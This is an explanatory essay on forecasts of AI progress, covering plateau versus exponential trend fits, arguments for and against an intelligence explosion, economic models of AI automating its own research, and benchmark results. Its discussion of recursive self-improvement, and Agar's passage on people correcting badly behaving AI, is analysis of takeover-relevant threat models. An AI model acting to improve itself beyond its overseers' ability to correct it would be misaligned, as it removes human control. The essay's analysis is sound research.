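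Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, build a mathematical model of AI progress in which each method has its own plateau. They use data from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of software tasks each AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues propose that the growth comes from two S-shaped curves multiplied together, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, where developers train the model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. In their fit, the first curve stopped accelerating in November 2024 and the second would do so in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless somebody found another breakthrough as big as reasoning.

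The fit is weak evidence. It uses only 15 models and has more adjustable parameters than METR's curve, and the paper presents it as a way to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not as a replacement for it. Alexander puts the paper at the top of a list of premature plateau forecasts because the next model released departed from the predicted curve.

A simplified version of the model, in which all the methods are present from the start, also conflicts with reported doubling times. The overall percentage growth rate drops each time a method flattens, so each doubling should take longer than the last. But the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that doublings have sped up, taking three to four months since 2024. Ge and colleagues can explain a speed-up if a new method joins the old ones partway, which is what they think reasoning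 did. The forecast then depends on whether another method will follow, which curve-fitting can't determine and which they leave to people who know the technology.

### Trusting a curve

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth. Thorstad (2024) recalls in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that their model predicted an infinite population by 2026. The curve was hyperbolic, so roughly, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

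A simple curve of this kind, starting from 3 billion people in 1960, reaches 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in about 2010. The actual population was about 5.6 billion in 1993 and 7 billion in 2010. The curve was nearly right for more than thirty years after its publication, then badly wrong, because people had begun to have fewer children and it did not account for that. Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

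He concludes that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that rapid growth will continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, not just that growth is rapid today. This is a serious problem for the explosion claim but a smaller one for the arrival claim, because a curve can pass the human level without approaching infinity.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar complaint about technology in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), which lists common reasons for mistaken predictions, including a careless faith in exponentials. In Inverse's summary, people assume that a technology will continue to advance at the pace it has so far. His example is the iPod, whose capacity he had extrapolated himself. In *The Other Exponentials* (MIT Technology Review, 2004), he noted that a $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 20 gigabytes early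 the next year. If capacity had kept doubling every year, a $400 player would have held about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone on sale that year held 256 gigabytes.

The slowdown happened partly because a pocket device could soon hold more music than most people owned. Demand for intelligence is unlikely to be satisfied that way. Rising cost is a more plausible obstacle. Ge and colleagues say basic language models have levelled off because making them larger is prohibitively expensive.

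Brooks and Thorstad show that trends slow down, but people who predict a slowdown also get the timing wrong. Alexander gives two examples besides the Ge paper. United Nations demographers kept forecasting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would slow, but it didn't.

He recommends understanding the process behind a trend, as an epidemiologist understands how a disease spreads. For people who can't, he offers Lindy's law, by which a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. A trend that has lasted *a* years then has a *b*/(*a* + *b*) chance of ending within the next *b* years. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the chance of its ending within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

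This rule gives different answers depending on which trend you pick. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, 20 months before Alexander's post. If progress now relies on reasoning, as Ge and colleagues think, the rule gives a 55 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years. Lindy's law is a good argument against assuming that a trend must break as soon as someone graphs it, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 22 and 55 per cent.

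### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's central principle is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He argues that we should give the claim of an intelligence explosion a low probability until its defenders produce many excellent reasons for it. Showing that a long period of very fast growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations suggest it, is not enough in his view. He also gives specific reasons to expect growth to slow, such as good ideas becoming harder to find.

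He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before we look at the specific evidence. Someone who starts at 1 per cent needs evidence that is 99 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 20 per cent needs evidence that is only four times likelier. Two people can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

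There is no agreed way to choose the starting point. Thorstad compares the explosion with other cases of rapid growth, which usually slowed. Someone else could compare it with the lasting increases in growth that farming and industry brought. The evidence needed also depends on how fast intelligence is supposed to grow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 per cent a year it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which would hardly count as an explosion. If it doubled every two years it would take only twenty years, but that claim would need much better evidence.

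The arrival claim is less extraordinary, since brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, and Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, including just short of human ability.

That is a good reply to someone who predicts a ceiling there. But a doubter can instead say that nobody knows where the ceiling is. People who are nearly certain in either direction have the most to prove, and they include Harris, who says "inevitably".

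### Hattiangadi and Häggström on unknown technology

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi thinks proponents have not met the burden of proof at all. In a 2026 video clip from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, she discusses the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, which relies on recursive self-improvement. She argues that nobody can state exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than us, because nobody knows how to build such a machine. If people knew, they would already have done it. She concludes that the scenario is "purely speculative" and gives us no rational basis for concern.

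Her colleague Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, answers in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. Nobody knows the full details of any technology that doesn't exist yet, so if the argument were sound, we would have to ignore all future technologies. By the same reasoning, economists could not forecast growth, since growth comes largely from new technology.

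His other example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of nuclear weapons. By Hattiangadi's standard, their letter had no rational basis because nobody had yet built a bomb.

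Häggström is right about the argument as she states it. The argument also falsely assumes that engineers must be able to state the operations of whatever they build. AlphaGo Zero's developers, for example, did not have to specify how to beat the best Go players, because the system learned this through training.

But the nuclear example also suggests a more reasonable demand, that a warning rest on a known mechanism. In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element in which it would work. By 1939 physicists had discovered that uranium atoms split and release neutrons, so the warning met that demand. A critic can fairly ask whether recursive self-improvement today is more like the chain reaction of 1933 or that of 1939. Evidence that AI systems already improve other AI systems would help answer that question.

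In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) separates unsolved problems that we should expect to solve from those for which we have no such expectation. His example of the first kind is building an electric car battery with a range of over 600 kilometres. He supposes that nobody could do this in 2016, but that battery designers only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing. Several cars have since passed that range. His example of the second kind is fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, since no existing technology suggested a way to do it.

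Agar also says that we don't know how to make the more powerful computers of the future, because if we did we would make them now. This is almost exactly Hattiangadi's premise, but Agar draws the opposite conclusion from it. He thinks we should expect better computers anyway, because we have a good idea of where the improvements will come from.

He thinks it reasonable to suppose that AI research will eventually produce human-level AI. He is not worried because he expects people to solve the control problem, the problem of making a superintelligence act in ways compatible with human interests. He argues that AI systems will only gradually become able to form and carry out plans. The early ones will be clumsy, so people will notice bad behaviour and correct it, much as parents correct a child, but with the advantage of access to the program. He also expects many such systems to keep one another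 in check. He concedes that some risk remains but thinks the benefits, such as better cancer treatment, justify it.

This reassurance depends on how fast AI improves. If AI systems went from clumsy to superhuman within weeks, people would have little time to make corrections. Agar is therefore assuming that the explosion claim is false, or at least that planning ability grows slowly. He also extrapolates from problems that engineers have solved to one that they haven't, so someone who rejects Harris's inference because trends can fail has the same reason to be careful with Agar's.

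### Direction, speed and scale

Williams accepts much of what the enthusiasts say. He identifies three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He is broadly sympathetic to sceptics who grant that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do what people do, but doubt that the changes will be as fast or as large as predicted.

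He holds that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than the enthusiasts expect. They don't show that the enthusiasts are wrong about the direction. He also knows of no conclusive argument against their views on speed, so he thinks collective decisions should allow for the chance that they are right.

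This distinction resolves much of the dispute over the word "speculative". A sceptic about speed and scale rejects or doubts the explosion claim but can accept the other three. But agreement about direction concedes less than it seems to, because in the example of the shrinking gains, ability improves every year without ever reaching the human level. To support the arrival claim, Williams's enthusiasts must also be right that progress goes far enough.

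### What should change a doubter's mind

If computers succeed at tasks that critics say they can't do, such as coping with Landgrebe and Smith's unfamiliar situations, fair-minded doubters should become more open to the claim that superintelligence is possible. Their doubt would be better founded if every new method failed for decades at one kind of task that people do easily.

The best evidence that steady progress will reach superintelligence would be gains that don't shrink, across a broad range of human work and through at least one change of method. A doubter has reason to check what the gains cost, because a trend that needs ever more money may stop when the money runs out. A test with a maximum score of 100 per cent is a poor guide, since scores have to level off even if ability keeps rising. The claim would look weaker if each new method added less than the last and the same tasks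 stayed out of reach.

The successor claim requires AI systems that choose research questions, run experiments, judge the results and produce a better AI system without human researchers. AI systems that write most of the code are a step towards this, but the remaining human researchers may be doing the essential work. An informative experiment would compare the results with and without those researchers.

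The claim of an intelligence explosion needs evidence that progress speeds up *because* AI does more of the research. If companies buy more computing power at the same time, that could explain the speed-up instead. A single acceleration would also be too little evidence because, as Thorstad argues, growth at one moment doesn't tell us whether it will last. Several generations of AI, each arriving faster than the one before and improving by at least as much, would be strong evidence. If AI took over more and more of the research and the pace stayed the same, there would be good reason to keep doubting the claim.

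## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

AI that designs AI causes an intelligence explosion only if its skill at research grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Bostrom put both factors into an equation in 2014. Economists and AI researchers have since written models that they can partly check against data.

### Bostrom's equation

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's book, gives the equation as

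dI/dt = O / R

The left-hand side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, rises over time. O is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Good's loop increases O, because a system that works on its own design contributes more effort as it becomes more intelligent.

Suppose that optimization power, O, is proportional to intelligence, I. If recalcitrance, R, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, and every doubling takes the same time. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence goes up by the same amount every year. If R falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve. If the first doubling takes 9 months, the next takes 4.5,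 the next 2.25, and so on. These times add up to 18 months, at which point intelligence becomes infinite.

Bostrom argues for falling recalcitrance from the history of computing. He supposes that people apply a roughly constant effort to a system and that its capacity still doubles every 18 months, which is about what Moore's law and better software had delivered. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if R falls as 1/I. Now let the system join in. If it starts by contributing as much as the people do, the equation becomes

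dI/dt = (c + I) × I

where c is the people's effort. From that moment, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. These are the figures that Thorstad reports for Bostrom's model. They depend entirely on the assumption about R.

Thorstad replies that neither of Bostrom's suppositions fits the record. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The chip industry's research effort also did not stay constant. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so companies had to do about eighteen times as much research to sustain Moore's law. Thorstad is right that this undermines Bostrom's argument,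 since recalcitrance rose during the period that was supposed to show it falling.

Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For instance, a new human-level system could read the whole Library of Congress, or its owners could buy more hardware for it. But a project has every incentive to make such easy improvements before its system reaches the human level, so few should be left by then. Language models were trained on much of the public internet long before they could do a researcher's work. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might take a system to superintelligence. That could happen, but Thorstad points out that Bostrom offers no evidence that it's likely.

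### Rising recalcitrance

Benthall works out what happens when recalcitrance rises with intelligence. He makes both O and R straight-line functions of I:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I gets large, the constants b and d become negligible and the rate approaches a/c, so intelligence grows linearly and there is no explosion. He complains that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. That's a little unfair because, as Thorstad notes, Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain emulations may soon meet diminishing returns. In one intermediate case, R rises only as the square root of I, and growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

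To find out how R behaves in practice, Benthall looks at prediction, which he takes to be part of any intelligence. A system that predicts by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better prior beliefs, but it can't choose these intelligently without evidence. Or it can collect better data, which requires it to interact with the outside world. He concludes that a program can't become much better at prediction just by rewriting itself.

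These limits may be far away. A program running a million times slower than its hardware allows could improve a lot before reaching them. Benthall's argument also applies mainly to a program sealed off from the world, whereas an AI system at a large company could run experiments in a data centre and learn from the results. He says the argument isn't decisive, but it does show that an explosion would need a supply of data and hardware as well as clever programming.

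### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers's version of the argument proceeds by generations and doesn't depend on Bostrom's equation. It relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in designers' intelligence always brings a proportional increase in their skill at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad disputes this thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence passes a thousand times its starting level in the 73rd generation. That takes less than a year and a half if each generation takes a week, but 73 years if each takes a year.

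The premise has to hold at every step. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the system never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting intelligence.

Chalmers supports the premise with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, but that it led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that the gains stay proportional through dozens of generations. He also objects that Chalmers shifts from design ability to intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could refer only to design ability, but the example would then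 no longer work, because the first computers had little or no design ability.

The first reply is enough on its own, because a premise about every generation needs evidence from more than one of them.

### Why ideas get harder to find

Apart from the burden of proof, Thorstad begins his case against fast growth by comparing research to fishing. The easiest fish in a pond are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. Research seems to work similarly. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

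He also argues that growth runs into physical limits. The smallest parts of the best transistors are about ten atoms across, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He adds that intelligence rises much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Researchers have applied exponentially more computing power to chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, but performance has improved only linearly.

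That last argument depends on the scale used. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning. A 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point advantage means a hundred to one. A program that gains 100 points a year is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither scale is obviously right, so we can't tell from the chess record whether intelligence lags behind hardware. Claims that intelligence is growing exponentially have the same problem.

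François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. His main example is science, where discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he argues that scientific progress stays roughly linear, despite exponentially more people and money, because each field gets harder and large groups are difficult to coordinate. He also thinks a mind's abilities depend heavily on its surroundings. In his view, whole civilisations build AI, using books and tools from earlier generations, so one clever machine would add little.

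More efficient AI software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, whereas a better microscope doesn't produce more biologists. Chollet's comparison with science is therefore good evidence about feedback loops in which people remain scarce, but weaker evidence about a loop that produces its own researchers. He could reasonably reply that nobody has seen such a loop.

### The test for an explosion

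In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether this kind of loop could make progress speed up through better software alone. They held compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems) fixed and assumed that AI does all the research.

Let S be the level of the software, measured by how much research AI can do on a given set of chips. Let C be all the research effort so far. The simplest version of the test has three steps:

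1. Software improves with cumulative effort according to S = C^r. Each doubling of C therefore doubles S r times. Economists call r the returns to research.
2. AI systems supply the effort, so the effort added each month is proportional to S.
3. Dividing the monthly effort by C shows that C grows at a rate proportional to C^(r−1), and S grows r times as fast.

Since C can only rise, the growth rate increases if r is above 1, stays the same if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

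The same result follows from considering one doubling at a time. To double S, researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the workforce has doubled too, so the time changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2. At an r of 1.3, each doubling takes 1.70 times as much work as the last and 0.85 times as long. At an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long.

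Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.9 years | 53 years | about 1,100 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.3 | 3.7 years | 5.4 years | 6.5 years |

A modest difference in r determines whether software progress accelerates explosively or slows down. With r at 1.3, the total time never exceeds about 81 months, however many doublings there are, whereas at 0.7 software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

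The test also changes how to interpret the chip industry's record. An eighteen-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. In the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That puts r for chips at roughly 5, far above the threshold. So ideas can get much harder to find, as Thorstad says, while each doubling of research effort still produces several doublings of transistor counts. This didn't lead to an explosion, because people were doing the research rather than the chips. The calculation doesn't refute Thorstad, since he denies that research ability rises in step with transistor counts, but it makes the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity much weaker evidence against an explosion than it appears.

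### What r seems to be

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan's group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90 per cent intervals are very wide, however:

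- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three include values below 1. At 0.38, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last.

The estimates may also contain errors that these intervals leave out. Companies were buying far more compute at the same time, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines, which would make r look too high. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, which could make r look too high or too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise r. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and also note that economists have checked such equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year.

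From the average of the three estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate how fast an explosion would be. They use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software quality and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. With a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software already improves the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

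The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but Ord explains that economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the 17 months become about 23 if λ is 1 and almost four years if λ is 0.5. So even if r is about 1.4, the speed of the explosion remains quite uncertain.

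The calculation may also be too conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out the jump in the number of researchers when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that jump separately. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models used about half a million tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's.

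### Scarce compute and slow experiments

Twenty million automated researchers would soon be waiting for computers, because AI research relies on experiments and a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

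The test can account for this by assuming that doubling the number of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips multiplies useful research effort by only 2^a, where a is less than 1. Growth then speeds up only if a × r is above 1. If a is 0.5, r has to exceed 2, and all three central estimates are too low. If adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments, a is 0 and the loop stops, whatever r is.

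Nobody has a good estimate of *a*. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it would increase the effective size of both the experiments and the training runs. But researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from small ones, and AI might get better at making these predictions.

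Another problem is that some discoveries are useful only on large machines. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much bigger gains at large scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. T is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a system of a given ability. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 multiplies capability a hundredfold, but raising it further has no effect.

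Some work is also slow however many researchers there are. Large training runs, for instance, can take three months or more. Thorstad calculates that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts", in which AI might quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, then stall until somebody improves the rest. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double that figure.

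These bottlenecks don't rule out an explosion. A company could keep improving one model after its main training instead of starting again, which would avoid some of the delay. Chan and colleagues also cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck from tasks that remain hard to automate. But they admit there is little data on which tasks those would be.

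### Are the loops strong enough yet?

The r test describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation already sustains itself. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep speeding up with no additional human researchers or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

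- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They set the first factor at 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year. They estimate the third at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and the product of the factors exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

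Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about that middle quantity, so they estimate it roughly from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so they conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the shortfall larger. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

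The conclusion still depends heavily on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate, by Ho, that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. Using tenfold instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which 9 per cent would exceed. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, since OpenAI says that the share of its research compute that runs internal coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth would raise the threshold again. The calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers companies should publish than for judging the current state of the loop.

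The middle quantity also seems to be rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past two years may understate how much the next point will help. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A second loop, in which better AI earns more money and that money pays for more chips, could add to the acceleration.

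They separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI development for self-improvement to continue. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising code without becoming a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Growth without infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. An equation that goes to infinity can still be useful if it fits the facts for a while, just as an exponential curve fits the early growth of a population. But he argues that the usual equations make infinite growth look easier than it is, because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice it comes in steps, because somebody has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one.

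Ord calls the length of one trip round this loop the *generation time*. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the steps are. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next one year and the next half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The schedules of real factories and training runs can't keep shrinking like this.

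In the worked example, with an r of 1.3 and a first doubling of 12 months, nine doublings take just over five years, and the tenth would take less than three months. If a generation can't be shorter than three months and can at most double the software, growth is exponential from the tenth doubling on, at sixteenfold a year. If each generation could more than double the software, growth could still speed up, but it would never become infinite.

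Ord thinks the most likely course has several phases. Progress begins at the exponential pace that human researchers set. It speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, settles into a much faster exponential when the generation time can't fall any further, and finally levels off. The ceiling might be the best possible intelligence, but it might also be the limit of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well short of perfect reasoning.

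Ord's more basic worry is that when A stands for efficiency, doubling it gives twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. He calls this a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He regards the efficiency models as a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But Chan and colleagues observe that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, so more copies may be a poor substitute for better ones.

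Ord also warns that measurements over a short period can't confirm that an explosion is under way, or rule one out. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. But the measure would never reach infinity even if this pattern continued, and the pattern could stop at any point. The estimates of r have the same weakness, since they describe past research by people and an explosion would depend on later values of r.

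None of this makes fast progress unlikely. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, a decade of progress at the old pace would take one year. This would require AI that can do most of the research, but not an r above 1.

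## Tests of how much human work AI can do

The models of self-improvement start from AI that can already do most or all of a researcher's work. Tests show how close today's systems are to doing that, and to doing every cognitive task that people do.

Success on these tests is stronger evidence than failure, because the next system may succeed where this one failed. Nobody can test every task, so even perfect scores wouldn't prove that machines can do them all. A good score is also weaker evidence the less the test resembles real work.

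### Unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion, created the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 with tasks meant to be easy for people but hard for AI. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. In December 2024 a version of o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, reached 87.5 per cent using a lot of computing power.

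ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. People can solve every game, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but the best AI system at launch scored 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

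The two setups use different *harnesses*, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

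The standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests them all in the same way. With it, the best score rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these two figures come from different harnesses. OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness made Sol look worse than it was.

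OpenAI's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person doesn't forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. So it learned these games from less experience than a typical successful player needed.

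The human score of 100 per cent is a group's score rather than a typical person's. For ARC-AGI-2, the middle test in the series, ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two testers had solved, out of up to ten who tried. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations at work. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

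### Questions for experts

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks, and a computer can check the answers. The best model solved about 5 per cent when Epoch released the tier in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent for the new model, and Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports 97.6 per cent.

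The test has no ordinary human score for comparison, because few mathematicians know enough fields to attempt most of the problems. The result is impressive, but the test covers only part of a mathematician's job. The problems are already stated and known to have answers, so the model doesn't have to choose a question worth asking. It can also get full marks for a correct answer even if its reasoning has a gap.

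Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, does something similar with about 2,500 questions from specialists in academic fields from classics to chemistry. The best models answered fewer than one in ten correctly at first, and more than a third by the end of that year. The first scores were low partly because the organisers had thrown out questions that leading models could already answer. No single person could answer most of the questions either, so a model may score below 50 per cent and still know more than any human candidate. The exam tests knowledge and reasoning on short questions, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a project.

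### METR's time horizons

METR calls the task lengths in Ge and colleagues' data *time horizons*. Its method, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains it, has four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each AI model tries every task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
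4. The time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80 per cent.

One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 16-hour horizon refers to the skilled person's time. The model itself may finish much sooner.

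| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

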